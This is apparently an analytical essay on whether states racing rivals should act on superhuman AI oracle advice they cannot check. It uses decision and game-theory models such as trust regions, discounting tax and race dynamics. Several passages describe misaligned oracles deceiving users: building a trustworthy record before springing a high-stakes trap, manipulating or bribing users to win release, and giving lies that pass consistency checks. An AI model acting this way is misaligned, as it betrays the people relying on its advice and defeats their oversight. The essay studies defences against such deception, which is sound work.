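# Competitive pressure to trust superhuman AI advice that cannot be checked

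## Why a rival changes the question of whether to trust an oracle

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and gives advice but takes no actions of its own. People read its answers and decide what to do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this arrangement as a way of living with a machine that is more intelligent than any human and whose goals might be flawed. Solving the problem of flawed goals in general had proved harder than researchers expected, so they looked at limiting what such a machine could do. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

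A misaligned oracle, meaning one whose goals differ from those of its users, can do harm through its answers only if somebody acts on them, and people can decline to. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, hope that such an oracle would fail to do significant harm partly because its users would not fully trust it. Anything that reduces that distrust therefore weakens the safeguard. Even with the distrust in place, Miller and colleagues expect the approach to work for only a short time at best.

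Bengio, Cohen and colleagues revived the idea in a new form in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They object to the AI industry's turn towards agents, systems that plan and act by themselves. Their alternative, a research plan for a system that had not been built, is a "Scientist AI" that only explains observations and attaches probabilities to answers. They accept that answers can still change the world, as an election forecast may sway the election. One of their remedies is to have the system make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist.

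*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world through its answers. It might manipulate or bribe the people who consult it, or give answers whose long-run effect is to bring about its own release. A careful reader could catch some of this. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) characterises superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and if an oracle reaches that level, no ministry or panel of experts can redo its reasoning.

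Some answers are still easy to check. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system produced in one batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. National strategy has no equivalent of Lean. Often the only way to test a plan fully is to carry it out, which makes the plan unverified advice, meaning advice whose soundness the user cannot establish before acting on it.

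A good record does not settle the matter either. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which a player opens two of many doors in turn, and an oracle of unknown loyalty suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. As long as the chance that the oracle is friendly is not too low, a friendly oracle suggests the door with the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never give that prize away, so a player who finds it knows the oracle is friendly and can trust its second suggestion. Now suppose one of the doors hides a trap that springs only if the player opens that door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle then does best by giving up the great prize in the first round so that the player trusts it in the second, and the player can no longer tell the two kinds of oracle apart.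 Advice to governments looks more like the game with the trap, because an oracle that has given sound advice on small matters for years may still give ruinous advice when the stakes are high.

A user who cannot check an oracle's advice can reasonably discount it, giving it less weight than it would deserve if the oracle were known to be honest. How much less depends on the stakes and on the alignment probability, which is the user's estimate of the chance that the oracle reports honestly. The discounting tax is the performance the user gives up by discounting advice that was sound.

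A user with no competitor can accept that tax, and early work on oracles mostly assumes such a user. Miller and colleagues build this assumption into their proposed experiment. They would train the opponent without any knowledge of oracles, because they expect people to ask a powerful oracle about the natural world before they ask it for help against adversaries who know it exists.

### Two states and two plans

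Suppose instead that two hostile states each own an oracle, and each asks how to secure its position for the next ten years. Each receives a long plan that its staff do not understand. State A starts carrying out its plan the next morning, while State B has reviewers study its plan for six months.

If both plans are sound, A gains a six-month lead because B reviewed its plan before acting on it. If A's plan is a trap, A suffers, and B either faces a weaker rival or shares in the damage, depending on the kind of damage. If B's plan is the trap, the review may save B, but only if the reviewers can recognise the flaw, and they may well not. In that case B ends the review about as unsure as it began, and six months behind. B's government can foresee all this on the first day, and may conclude that it should also start immediately.

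That conclusion needs four conditions.

1. Sound advice must give a real advantage over a rival who does without it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, have a small game that isolates this advantage. A treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and two players each search one place. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and two players who both find it get 1/2 each. (If both miss it, they also get 1/2 each.) Without advice each averages 1/2. If an AI tells one player where to look, that player averages 3/4 and the other 1/4. If it tells both, they are back at 1/2. Both players trust the AI here, so the game measures what sound advice is worth and has no bearing on whether to believe it.

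2. The user must be unable to check the advice in time. If a player has to choose inputs to a mathematical function and can easily compute the output, Miller and colleagues point out, a hostile oracle can do no worse than waste a little of the player's time. Speed matters as much as possibility. A six-month review is useless in a contest that ends in three.

3. The rival must follow its own oracle more fully, or the cautious side must believe that it does. Two equally sceptical states pay much the same tax and neither falls behind. Belief is enough to move a government, though, and this belief is hard to test, since outsiders can watch what a state does and will seldom learn whether a machine suggested it.

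4. Losing must be bad enough to bear comparison with the harm of following bad advice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competing AI developers, express this as a number they call enmity, written *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins and has no reason to hurry. At *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so a team that loses through caution has saved nothing by it.

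These conditions do not always hold. Two firms competing over the price of a commodity probably don't meet the second condition, because they can try a new price in one town and look at the sales. They may not meet the fourth either. The hard cases are fast contests in which the stakes are close to survival and the advice concerns events that happen only once.

### Overtrust and miscalibration

Suppose State B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the oracle is aligned. It would spend the six months checking if it had no rival, but because A is already moving, it follows the plan at once. B's estimate hasn't changed, but waiting has become more dangerous. This is overtrust, which means acting on advice more fully than the same actor would without a rival, given the same beliefs about the advice's reliability. Overtrust can be individually rational, since following the plan may be the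 better of B's two bad options given what A is doing.

Miscalibration is a mistaken belief about how reliable the adviser is. A government that puts the alignment probability at 95 per cent when the evidence supports 70 is miscalibrated, whether or not it has a rival. An actor can have either fault without the other, and the remedies differ. Better tests of the oracle would help the miscalibrated government but may do nothing for B, whose estimate was already correct and who needs a reason to think that A will wait.

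In chess, it can be rational to follow a suspect adviser. Miller and colleagues observe that a player in a nearly hopeless position would probably take the oracle's advice even while thinking it most likely hostile, because the player expects to lose without help. This is a problem for them because an experimenter learns nothing from blind following about how to handle doubtful advice. They suggest avoiding it with a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score rather than the chance of winning. The player would then almost never follow blindly, because the result can always get much worse.

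International rivalry is usually closer to the modified Go than to chess, because a state that loses ground to a competitor can still lose its population and cities. The chess argument therefore supports following a suspect oracle only when defeat is already close to the worst possible outcome, which is the extreme form of the fourth condition.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Whether both sides end up following the advice unchecked depends on the kind of game they are in, and two kinds recur in the literature on arms races. Here, defection means following the advice unchecked, and restraint means checking it first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other's choice.

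The treasure game of Mattsson and colleagues can turn into either one with a single addition, which is not in their paper. Suppose that following an oracle carries a risk of catastrophe, that the catastrophe strikes both sides whichever of them followed, and that a second follower adds no further risk. Write *d* for the expected cost to each side. One side's average payoffs are then:

| | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.4 |
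|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side follows | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This side alone follows | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The rival alone follows | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Both sides follow | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At *d* = 0.1, a side does better by following the advice whatever its rival does. It gets 0.65 instead of 0.50 if the rival doesn't follow, and 0.40 instead of 0.15 if the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides follow and get 0.40 each when they could have had 0.50. At *d* = 0.4, the game is a trust dilemma. A side that follows alone drops from 0.50 to 0.35, so it has no reason to go first. But if its rival has already followed, the danger is there anyway, and following raises its payoff from −0.15 to 0.10. The change between the two games comes at *d* = 1/4, which is exactly the advantage that one-sided advice gives.

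In the trust dilemma, each side will hold back if it has a credible assurance that the other is doing the same. That assurance is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because following the advice is still better against a rival who waits, so restraint requires a penalty or some other change in the payoffs. The trust dilemma in this game also depends on the assumption that the catastrophe is shared. If a bad plan hurts only the state that follows it, each side follows when the expected harm is below 1/4 and refrains when it is above, whatever its rival does.

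### Building AI and relying on it

Talk of an "AI race" conflates two contests, one to build the most capable system and one to rely more on the systems that a state or firm already has. A state could lead in the first and trail in the second. RAND (2026) divides national competition into five races, and lists developing artificial general intelligence, gaining military benefits from AI and adopting it across the economy separately. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that Western leaders fixate on the biggest models while China may be years ahead in using AI in ports, power grids and hospitals.

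Most published evidence concerns competition to build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* models developers who decide how many safety precautions to give up in order to finish first, although Armstrong and colleagues add that their model can apply to other competitions. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on the pursuit of general AI, particularly by the United States and China. There is less work on competitive pressure to rely on AI, though Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that organisations which keep humans in charge will lose ground to those that do not. Evidence about adoption also needs care, because an organisation can adopt AI without deferring to it. For example, a port that schedules its cranes by machine can check within a day whether the containers moved, so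 it does not have to take the schedule on trust.

Findings about races to build AI apply only partly to races to rely on its advice. Both involve a tradeoff between speed and precaution. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, one team wins and only that team's level of safety matters. When states rely on oracles, two can do so at the same time, and either oracle can mislead its user. A government also makes a new decision with each piece of advice and may be able to stop halfway, whereas a developer commits itself over years.

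A state that follows its oracle more fully may not gain on a state that checks the advice. RAND argues that the value of AI to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption, and the Stimson Center expects public trust and safety to decide the contest more than speed. These are policy analysts' judgements, not measurements, but if they are right, the first of the four conditions fails more often than a nervous government would assume.

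## How far a lone decision-maker should discount doubtful advice

A user with no rival has to weigh the benefit of following an oracle's advice if the oracle is honest against the possible harm if it is not. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a right decision has a value of 1 and an ordinary error has a value of 0. The user is right 60 per cent of the time when deciding alone, and an honest oracle is right 95 per cent of the time. Following a dishonest oracle has a value of −5, because it can steer the user into a disaster that ordinary error would not have caused.

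Ignoring the oracle is therefore worth 0.6. Following it yields 0.95 on average if the oracle is aligned, which has probability α, and −5 if it is not, so its expected value is 5.95α − 5. That exceeds 0.6 only when α is above about 0.94. Compared with ignoring the oracle, following it gains the user 0.35 if it is aligned and loses 5.6 if it is not, so the odds of alignment have to be better than 5.6 to 0.35, or 16 to 1.

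At α = 0.9, following the oracle yields only 0.355 on average, so the user should ignore it. But the oracle is honest nine times in ten, and in those cases ignoring it loses her 0.35, which is the discounting tax in this example. Averaged over honest and dishonest oracles, the tax is 0.315 and the protection from ignoring the oracle is worth 0.56, so caution leaves a lone user 0.245 better off. She has no rival who could profit from her caution by following its own oracle. She should give up at most 0.315 for a perfect test of the oracle's honesty, since such a test would let her follow an honest oracle and ignore a dishonest one.

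The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a dishonest oracle can do:

| Cost of following a dishonest oracle | Follow only if α exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.993 |

The threshold depends much less on how good the oracle is. If an honest oracle were right every time, the threshold would fall only to 0.93, while the tax would rise to 0.40. A more capable oracle therefore increases what the user loses by being cautious, without giving them much more reason to trust it. The user's own ability matters more. Someone who is right only 30 per cent of the time alone should follow the oracle at α = 0.9 because, like a chess player in a lost position, they have less to lose from bad advice.

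### Trust regions

The example offers only two choices, but many decisions allow something in between. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out what a user should do when she can follow advice partially. In their model, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the user starts with a known probability for each. An adviser sees evidence about the state and reports a belief, such as an 80 per cent chance that a patient is ill. The user combines this report with her private information and chooses an action.

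With probability α the adviser reports its belief truthfully. Otherwise it may report anything at all. The user does not know which adviser she has, or how a misaligned one would behave, so she chooses the rule that gives her the best guarantee:

guaranteed payoff = α × (payoff with an honest adviser) + (1 − α) × (lowest payoff that any dishonest adviser could bring about)

Dworczak and Smolin stress that the second term reflects the fact that the user cannot rule anything out. She need not believe a misaligned AI would try to hurt her.

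They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to a trust region, a connected set of beliefs that the user accepts at face value. If a report falls inside the region, she updates on it as if the adviser were honest. If it falls outside, she acts as if the adviser had reported a belief on the region's boundary, choosing the one that would lead to the smallest loss if the original report were true. With only two states, the region is an interval around her starting probability, and she treats any more extreme report as if it were the nearest endpoint.

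Their main illustration is a doctor who decides whether to order more tests after an AI system has read an X-ray. Suppose that illness and health are equally likely beforehand, that honest AI reports spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the doctor's own judgement is equally informative, and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. The lower end of the trust region is then

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

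for any α above one half, and the upper end is 1 minus that. The table applies this formula to an honest report that the patient is 99 per cent likely to be ill. The last column, which is a calculation from the model and not a figure in the paper, gives the doctor's chance of then making the right decision.

| α | Reports taken at face value | A report of 99% counts as | Chance of the right decision |
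|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% | 64% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% | 76% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% | 92% | 98% |

A doctor who trusted the report completely would be right 99 per cent of the time. At α = 0.9 the discounting tax on this report is therefore about five percentage points, while an honest report of 70 per cent carries no tax. In this version of the model the tax grows with the square of the distance between the report and the edge of the trust region, so it is largest for the reports that would have helped the doctor most.

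The tax is small partly because a dishonest AI can cause nothing worse than an ordinary mistake here, and partly because the doctor has evidence of her own. Suppose her examination suggests only a 20 per cent chance of illness. If she took an honest AI report of 99 per cent at face value, her estimate would rise to 96 per cent. If she discounts the report to 76 per cent, her estimate rises only to 44 per cent, and she doesn't order the tests.

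### Why surprising advice suffers most

A dishonest adviser does the most damage by moving the user as far as possible from the truth, so it has little reason to send moderate reports. In the equilibrium that Dworczak and Smolin construct, only the honest adviser sends reports inside the trust region, so the user can believe them. Both advisers send reports outside it, in proportions that make the region's boundary the user's correct estimate after any such report.

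A simpler case shows how steep the discount can be. Suppose an oracle always knows whether some event will happen, and a government puts the chance of the event at 1 per cent. The oracle is honest with probability 0.9 and otherwise always states the opposite of the truth. It now predicts the event. Either the oracle is honest and the event is coming, which has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or it is dishonest and the event is not coming, which has probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The government should therefore raise its estimate from 1 per cent to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. Had the oracle predicted that the event would not happen, the government could have trusted the prediction almost completely, but it would have learned little because it was already 99 per cent sure.

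This is a problem for anyone who hopes to gain from a superhuman adviser. Advice that a government would have reached anyway is easy to accept and adds little. An oracle is worth having for the advice its owners find hard to believe, which is also the advice a dishonest oracle has most to gain by lying about.

The user need not be equally sceptical in both directions. Dworczak and Smolin show that the trust region shifts towards beliefs at which her best action is less sensitive to new information. If missing an illness is worse than ordering a needless test, the doctor accepts more alarming reports than before and becomes more suspicious of reassuring ones. By the same reasoning, a government that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm would trust alarming advice more and reassuring advice less.

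### When advice is worth hearing at all

With two states, the trust region shrinks to the user's starting belief once α, the probability that the adviser is honest, falls to one half, and she ignores the adviser. At one half, a dishonest adviser can always reverse the truth, which makes "yes" equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, so she learns nothing from the advice.

More states make this kind of jamming harder. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be in any of ten places. An honest adviser names the right place, and a dishonest one picks one of the nine wrong places at random. Even if the adviser is honest with probability of only α = 0.2, the named place holds the treasure with probability 0.2, and each of the others with probability of about 0.09. Searching the named place therefore doubles the user's chance compared with a blind guess. Following the advice becomes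 useless only when α falls to 1/10. Dworczak and Smolin prove more generally that with N states, the threshold for gaining anything from the adviser can be as low as 1/N if the adviser's information is rich enough, and is never above one half if the user can make use of every piece of information.

Above the threshold, advice has some value, but the user may still have to discount it very heavily, so the threshold alone does not justify following an oracle that is probably dishonest. The low figure for following in the treasure example also depends on the wrong places being empty. If one of them hides a trap that causes a loss of 5, a dishonest adviser can name the trap every time. A user who is free not to search should then follow the advice only when α is above 5/6.

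The threshold for following advice is also higher when the user has few actions to choose from. With two actions and no private information, Dworczak and Smolin find that the best rule is either to always follow the advice or to ignore it, except in borderline cases. Suppose a government can launch or cancel an operation. Half of such operations gain 2 and half lose 6, so without advice it is best to cancel. An honest oracle approves only the good ones, so following it gains 1 on average. A dishonest oracle approves only the bad ones, so following it loses 3 on average. If α is the probability that the oracle is honest, following beats cancelling when α − 3(1 − α) > 0, which means α must be above 3/4. Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the advice gives the average of the two payoffs, which can never beat the better one.

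The opening example has the same structure, which is why its user follows the advice either completely or not at all. How much a cautious state loses therefore depends partly on whether it can carry out only some of what its oracle recommends. It can adopt half of a recommended budget increase, for example, but signing a treaty or launching a surprise attack is all or nothing.

### Limiting what the adviser can influence

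Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) finds a middle course for yes-or-no decisions by restricting what the AI is told. In their model, a hospital knows what share of its patients need a treatment but not which ones. Its payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, -1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The hospital gives the AI an additional attribute of each patient and asks how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but its answer has to agree with the totals the hospital already knows.

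A hostile AI can pass that check and still cause harm. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need treatment, and the attribute picks out exactly those patients. An honest AI reports this, and the hospital earns 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in that group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60 per cent do. That is still 40 per cent of all patients, so the totals agree. The hospital treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

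The hospital could also choose an attribute that singles out just under 20 per cent of patients. An honest AI could then achieve at most about 0.2, but a hostile one could do at most about 0.2 of damage, because it could not argue for treating the other 80 per cent without contradicting the records. With these payoffs, the hospital should use the full attribute when the alignment probability is above 2/3, the restricted one when it is between 1/2 and 2/3, and none when it is below 1/2. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the restricted attribute offers no advantage, and the hospital should again use either the full attribute or none.

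The hospital can hedge because its decision is made up of many separate cases and it has records to test the totals against. A state could handle some decisions this way, for example by letting an oracle choose which few shipments to inspect. But a ten-year plan is a single case with no comparable records, so the method offers little protection.

### An unknown alignment probability

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given. For a single decision, a user who is unsure of α can use its average, because the payoff from any fixed rule is linear in α. If she thinks α is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.97, she can use 0.91, and in the opening example she would ignore the oracle. But a small error in the average can reverse the answer. She should ignore the oracle there at 0.93 and follow it at 0.95, and nobody has a method for measuring a superhuman system's honesty to within two percentage points.

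The user can learn more by testing the system without revealing that it is a test. In a model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, which Fudenberg and Liang describe, misaligned systems either eventually reveal themselves or behave well throughout to avoid detection. With enough tests, the user does as well as if she knew whether the system was aligned. The result requires an AI that has imperfect recall and cannot tell tests from real tasks. That seems plausible for reading X-rays, but less so for advice in an international crisis, where the user would need many tests, each convincingly imitating a whole world of news and intelligence.

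### Misaligned but not hostile

The worst-case rule protects against an adviser that uses every opportunity to do harm. Most bad advisers are less hostile, and economists have long studied them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the truth but prefers a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the listener. This is the founding model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect either side's payoff. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

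In the standard textbook version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the adviser wants an action that is higher than the listener's ideal by a fixed amount *b*. If the listener believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them. Vaguer reports can still be credible, and they can be more precise when *b* is smaller. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", because an adviser who sees exactly 0.3 is indifferent between the actions they lead to. With *b* = 0.01, there can be seven reports, each covering a different interval. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the adviser can convey nothing.

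Dworczak and Smolin point out that with a trust region, an honest adviser's moderate reports are communicated perfectly and its extreme ones are not, whereas a constant bias makes reports less precise in general. The user should therefore treat a biased adviser's precise figures as rough ones, but cap the extreme reports of an adviser that may be hostile. She needs some idea of which kind she faces. The cheap-talk model also assumes that she knows the size and direction of the bias, which the owner of a misaligned oracle generally would not.

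Advice may also be merely noisy. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes a decision-maker who treats it that way. If she considers the advice three times as precise as her own prior estimate, she moves three-quarters of the way from that estimate to the adviser's figure, however extreme it is. This is a sensible response to honest error, but a dishonest adviser can move her as far as it likes by reporting a sufficiently extreme figure. A government that discounts its oracle's advice by a fixed percentage is therefore still exposed to deception.

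An AI adviser can lose most of its value by being misaligned, even if it isn't hostile. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider an AI that sees a string of bits and wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible, while the user wants to guess correctly. They prove that when the AI chooses its signals to best serve its own goal, the user's score is at most 3/2 of what she could achieve with no advice. If the bits are statistically independent, she gains nothing. She is not worse off either, because a user who understands how the AI chooses its signals can always fall back on what she already knew. Such an adviser deprives her of help she could have had, but doesn't cause a loss like the −5 in the opening example.

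Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, reach a more permissive conclusion by considering particular kinds of decision. People let financial advisers invest for them despite a conflict of interest over fees, because the advisers' skill outweighs the conflict. Herrmann and colleagues show that a decision-maker needs near-perfect alignment to be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI, but not to delegate some of them. They add that delegating can change which decisions arise, since a more capable agent may enter high-stakes negotiations that its owner would never have faced. The relevant alignment probability is then the chance that the oracle is honest about the kind of question at hand, which a government may have good reason to put high for freight schedules and low for nuclear strategy.

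These results weaken the case for caution less when the user cannot rule out severe harm. In the opening example, the user with α = 0.9 should follow the oracle if the worst outcome of following a misaligned one were a loss of 1. Losses from everyday advice are probably limited in this way. For advice on matters of survival, where the user cannot say what a misaligned system would aim at, the worst-case rule seems no more cautious than that ignorance warrants.

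### Advice given more than once

Repeated advice lets the user learn about the adviser, but how much she learns depends on the adviser's patience. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser whose motives the listener does not know and who can demonstrate reliability only by acting reliably. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but in some situations benefits from exploiting that reputation.

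In the opening example, α = 0.9, so the odds of honesty are 9 to 1, and the user needs 16 to 1 to follow the oracle's advice. Suppose a dishonest oracle would give a recognisably bad answer to one routine question in ten, and an honest one never would. If none of the first six answers is recognisably bad, the odds rise to about 17 to 1, and the user can follow the oracle on the question that matters. If a dishonest oracle would instead answer every routine question perfectly, like the hostile oracle in the game with the trap, a thousand good answers would leave the odds at 9 to 1.

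The user has still benefited from the thousand answers. On questions where a dishonest oracle can cause only an ordinary error, the threshold is 0.63, so she is right to follow it at α = 0.9 and incurs no discounting tax. On questions where it could cause her a loss of 5, she should keep deciding for herself.

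## A race model of trusting and checking an oracle

A lone user who ignores sound advice loses only the benefit of that advice, but a state with a rival may also lose the contest. The usual starting point for working out how much this matters is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues wrote as a technical report in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. It is about the race to build an AI, so it has to be adapted to fit states that take advice from one.

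### The race to build an AI

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is enmity.

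The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 10, capabilities range over ten points and a team gains only one point by abandoning all its precautions, so doing this seldom changes the winner. If *µ* is close to 0, the least careful team almost always wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams then have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

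- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, which is the chance that its capability falls short of its best rival's by less than *ε*.
- Each extra win is worth *es*, because winning yields *s* on average and losing to an equally careful rival yields (1 − *e*)*s*. The gain is therefore *ε* × *es*/*µ*.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

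The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops when *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, *s* falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each trimming its precautions in response to the others. If two teams start with complete safety, at 1, and take turns to adjust, the first team's best reply is 0.82. The second team's best reply to that is 0.70, and the next replies are 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, approaching 0.5. At 0.5, each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed at 1, but half of the wins are now disasters.

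Information usually raises the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they would probably lose otherwise. With two teams and *e* = *µ* = 1, a team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and the higher of two random capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67 per cent.

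If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e* before the second team would gain by overtaking it. With *e* = *µ* = 1, the gap between two random capabilities averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67 per cent.

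The table gives the risk of disaster for *µ* = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column here, but it can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

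### Reading safety as checking

To apply the model to oracles, let *s* be the amount of checking a state does before it acts on advice, and let *c* be everything else that helps it win, such as its economy, its army and its own analysts. In the score *c* − *s*, subtracting *s* accounts for the time that checking takes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar tradeoff, in which alignment work slows capability growth, so rivals cut alignment work to the minimum.

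The analogy is weakest at *s* = 0. A team that builds an AI with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, while a state that checks nothing comes to harm only if its oracle is dishonest. Let *m* be the probability that the oracle is dishonest, which is 1 minus the alignment probability. If the chance of disaster is *m*(1 − *s*) instead of 1 − *s*, Armstrong and colleagues' derivation needs a small change that is not in their paper.

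Suppose no state does any checking, so that a win is safe with probability 1 − *m*. A state that starts to check a little gives up *e*(1 − *m*)/*µ* per unit of checking, because it wins less often. It gains only *m*/*n*, because checking helps only if the state wins and its oracle is dishonest. It will therefore do no checking at all if

*m*/(1 − *m*) < *en*/*µ*.

For two states with *e* = *µ* = 1, this is true whenever *m* is below 2/3. At *m* = 0.1 neither state checks its oracle's advice, and the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. The risk in the original model is much higher, at 50 per cent, even though the teams there keep half their precautions. As *m* increases, the risk rises to a peak of 67 per cent at *m* = 2/3. Beyond that point the states begin to check, and the risk falls, reaching 50 per cent when both oracles are certain to be dishonest.

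The choice is also nearly all or nothing when *en*/*µ* is small. At *en*/*µ* = 0.1, states check nothing if *m* is below about 9 per cent and everything if *m* is above 10 per cent.

Other differences are harder to fix. The race model assumes that precautions work and that everyone knows how much safety each unit of precaution adds. Reviewers of a superhuman plan may not know whether their review has achieved anything. No one knows what value *µ* would have in a contest between states, either.

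### Two states with an oracle each

In the race model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in a simpler game both oracles can. This game does not come from the literature, and its numbers are illustrative.

Two states each own an oracle, and each state either follows its oracle's advice as given or checks it first. A safe win, a rival's safe win and a disaster are worth the same as in the race. Each oracle that a state follows is dishonest with probability *m*, independently of the other, and following a dishonest oracle causes a disaster for both states. A state that checks never acts on dishonest advice. If there is no disaster, two states with the same policy are equally likely to win, and a follower beats a checker with probability *w*.

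Take *e* = 0.5 and *w* = 1, so that a follower with an honest oracle always beats a checker.

- If both states check, each has an even chance of 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75.
- A state that follows while its rival checks gets 1 if its oracle is honest, which averages 1 − *m*.
- A state that checks while its rival follows gets 0.5 if the rival's oracle is honest, which averages 0.5(1 − *m*).
- If both follow, both oracles have to be honest, so each state averages 0.75(1 − *m*)².

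| | *m* = 0.1 | *m* = 0.3 | *m* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| This state follows, the rival checks | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| This state checks, the rival follows | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Both follow | 0.6075 | 0.3675 | 0.27 |

At *m* = 0.1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Following the oracle gives a state a payoff of 0.90 instead of 0.75 if its rival checks, and 0.6075 instead of 0.45 if its rival follows. Both states therefore follow, with a 19 per cent chance of disaster, although both would prefer mutual checking.

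At *m* = 0.3 the game is a trust dilemma, which is how *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to build superintelligence. A state that expects its rival to check does better by checking too, with 0.75 instead of 0.70. If it expects its rival to follow, it does slightly better by following, with 0.3675 instead of 0.35. When both follow, the chance of disaster is 51 per cent, and each state accepts that risk for an advantage of less than 0.02 over checking.

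At *m* = 0.4 checking is better whatever the rival does. Caution survives here without a treaty or any trust between the two states.

The boundaries between these cases follow from the payoffs. With *w* = 1 and any level of enmity, mutual checking pays 1 − *e*/2. Following is better against a checker if

1 − *m* > 1 − *e*/2, which means *m* < *e*/2.

Following is better against a follower if (1 − *m*)²(1 − *e*/2) > (1 − *m*)(1 − *e*). Dividing both sides by 1 − *m* and rearranging gives

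*m* < *e*/(2 − *e*).

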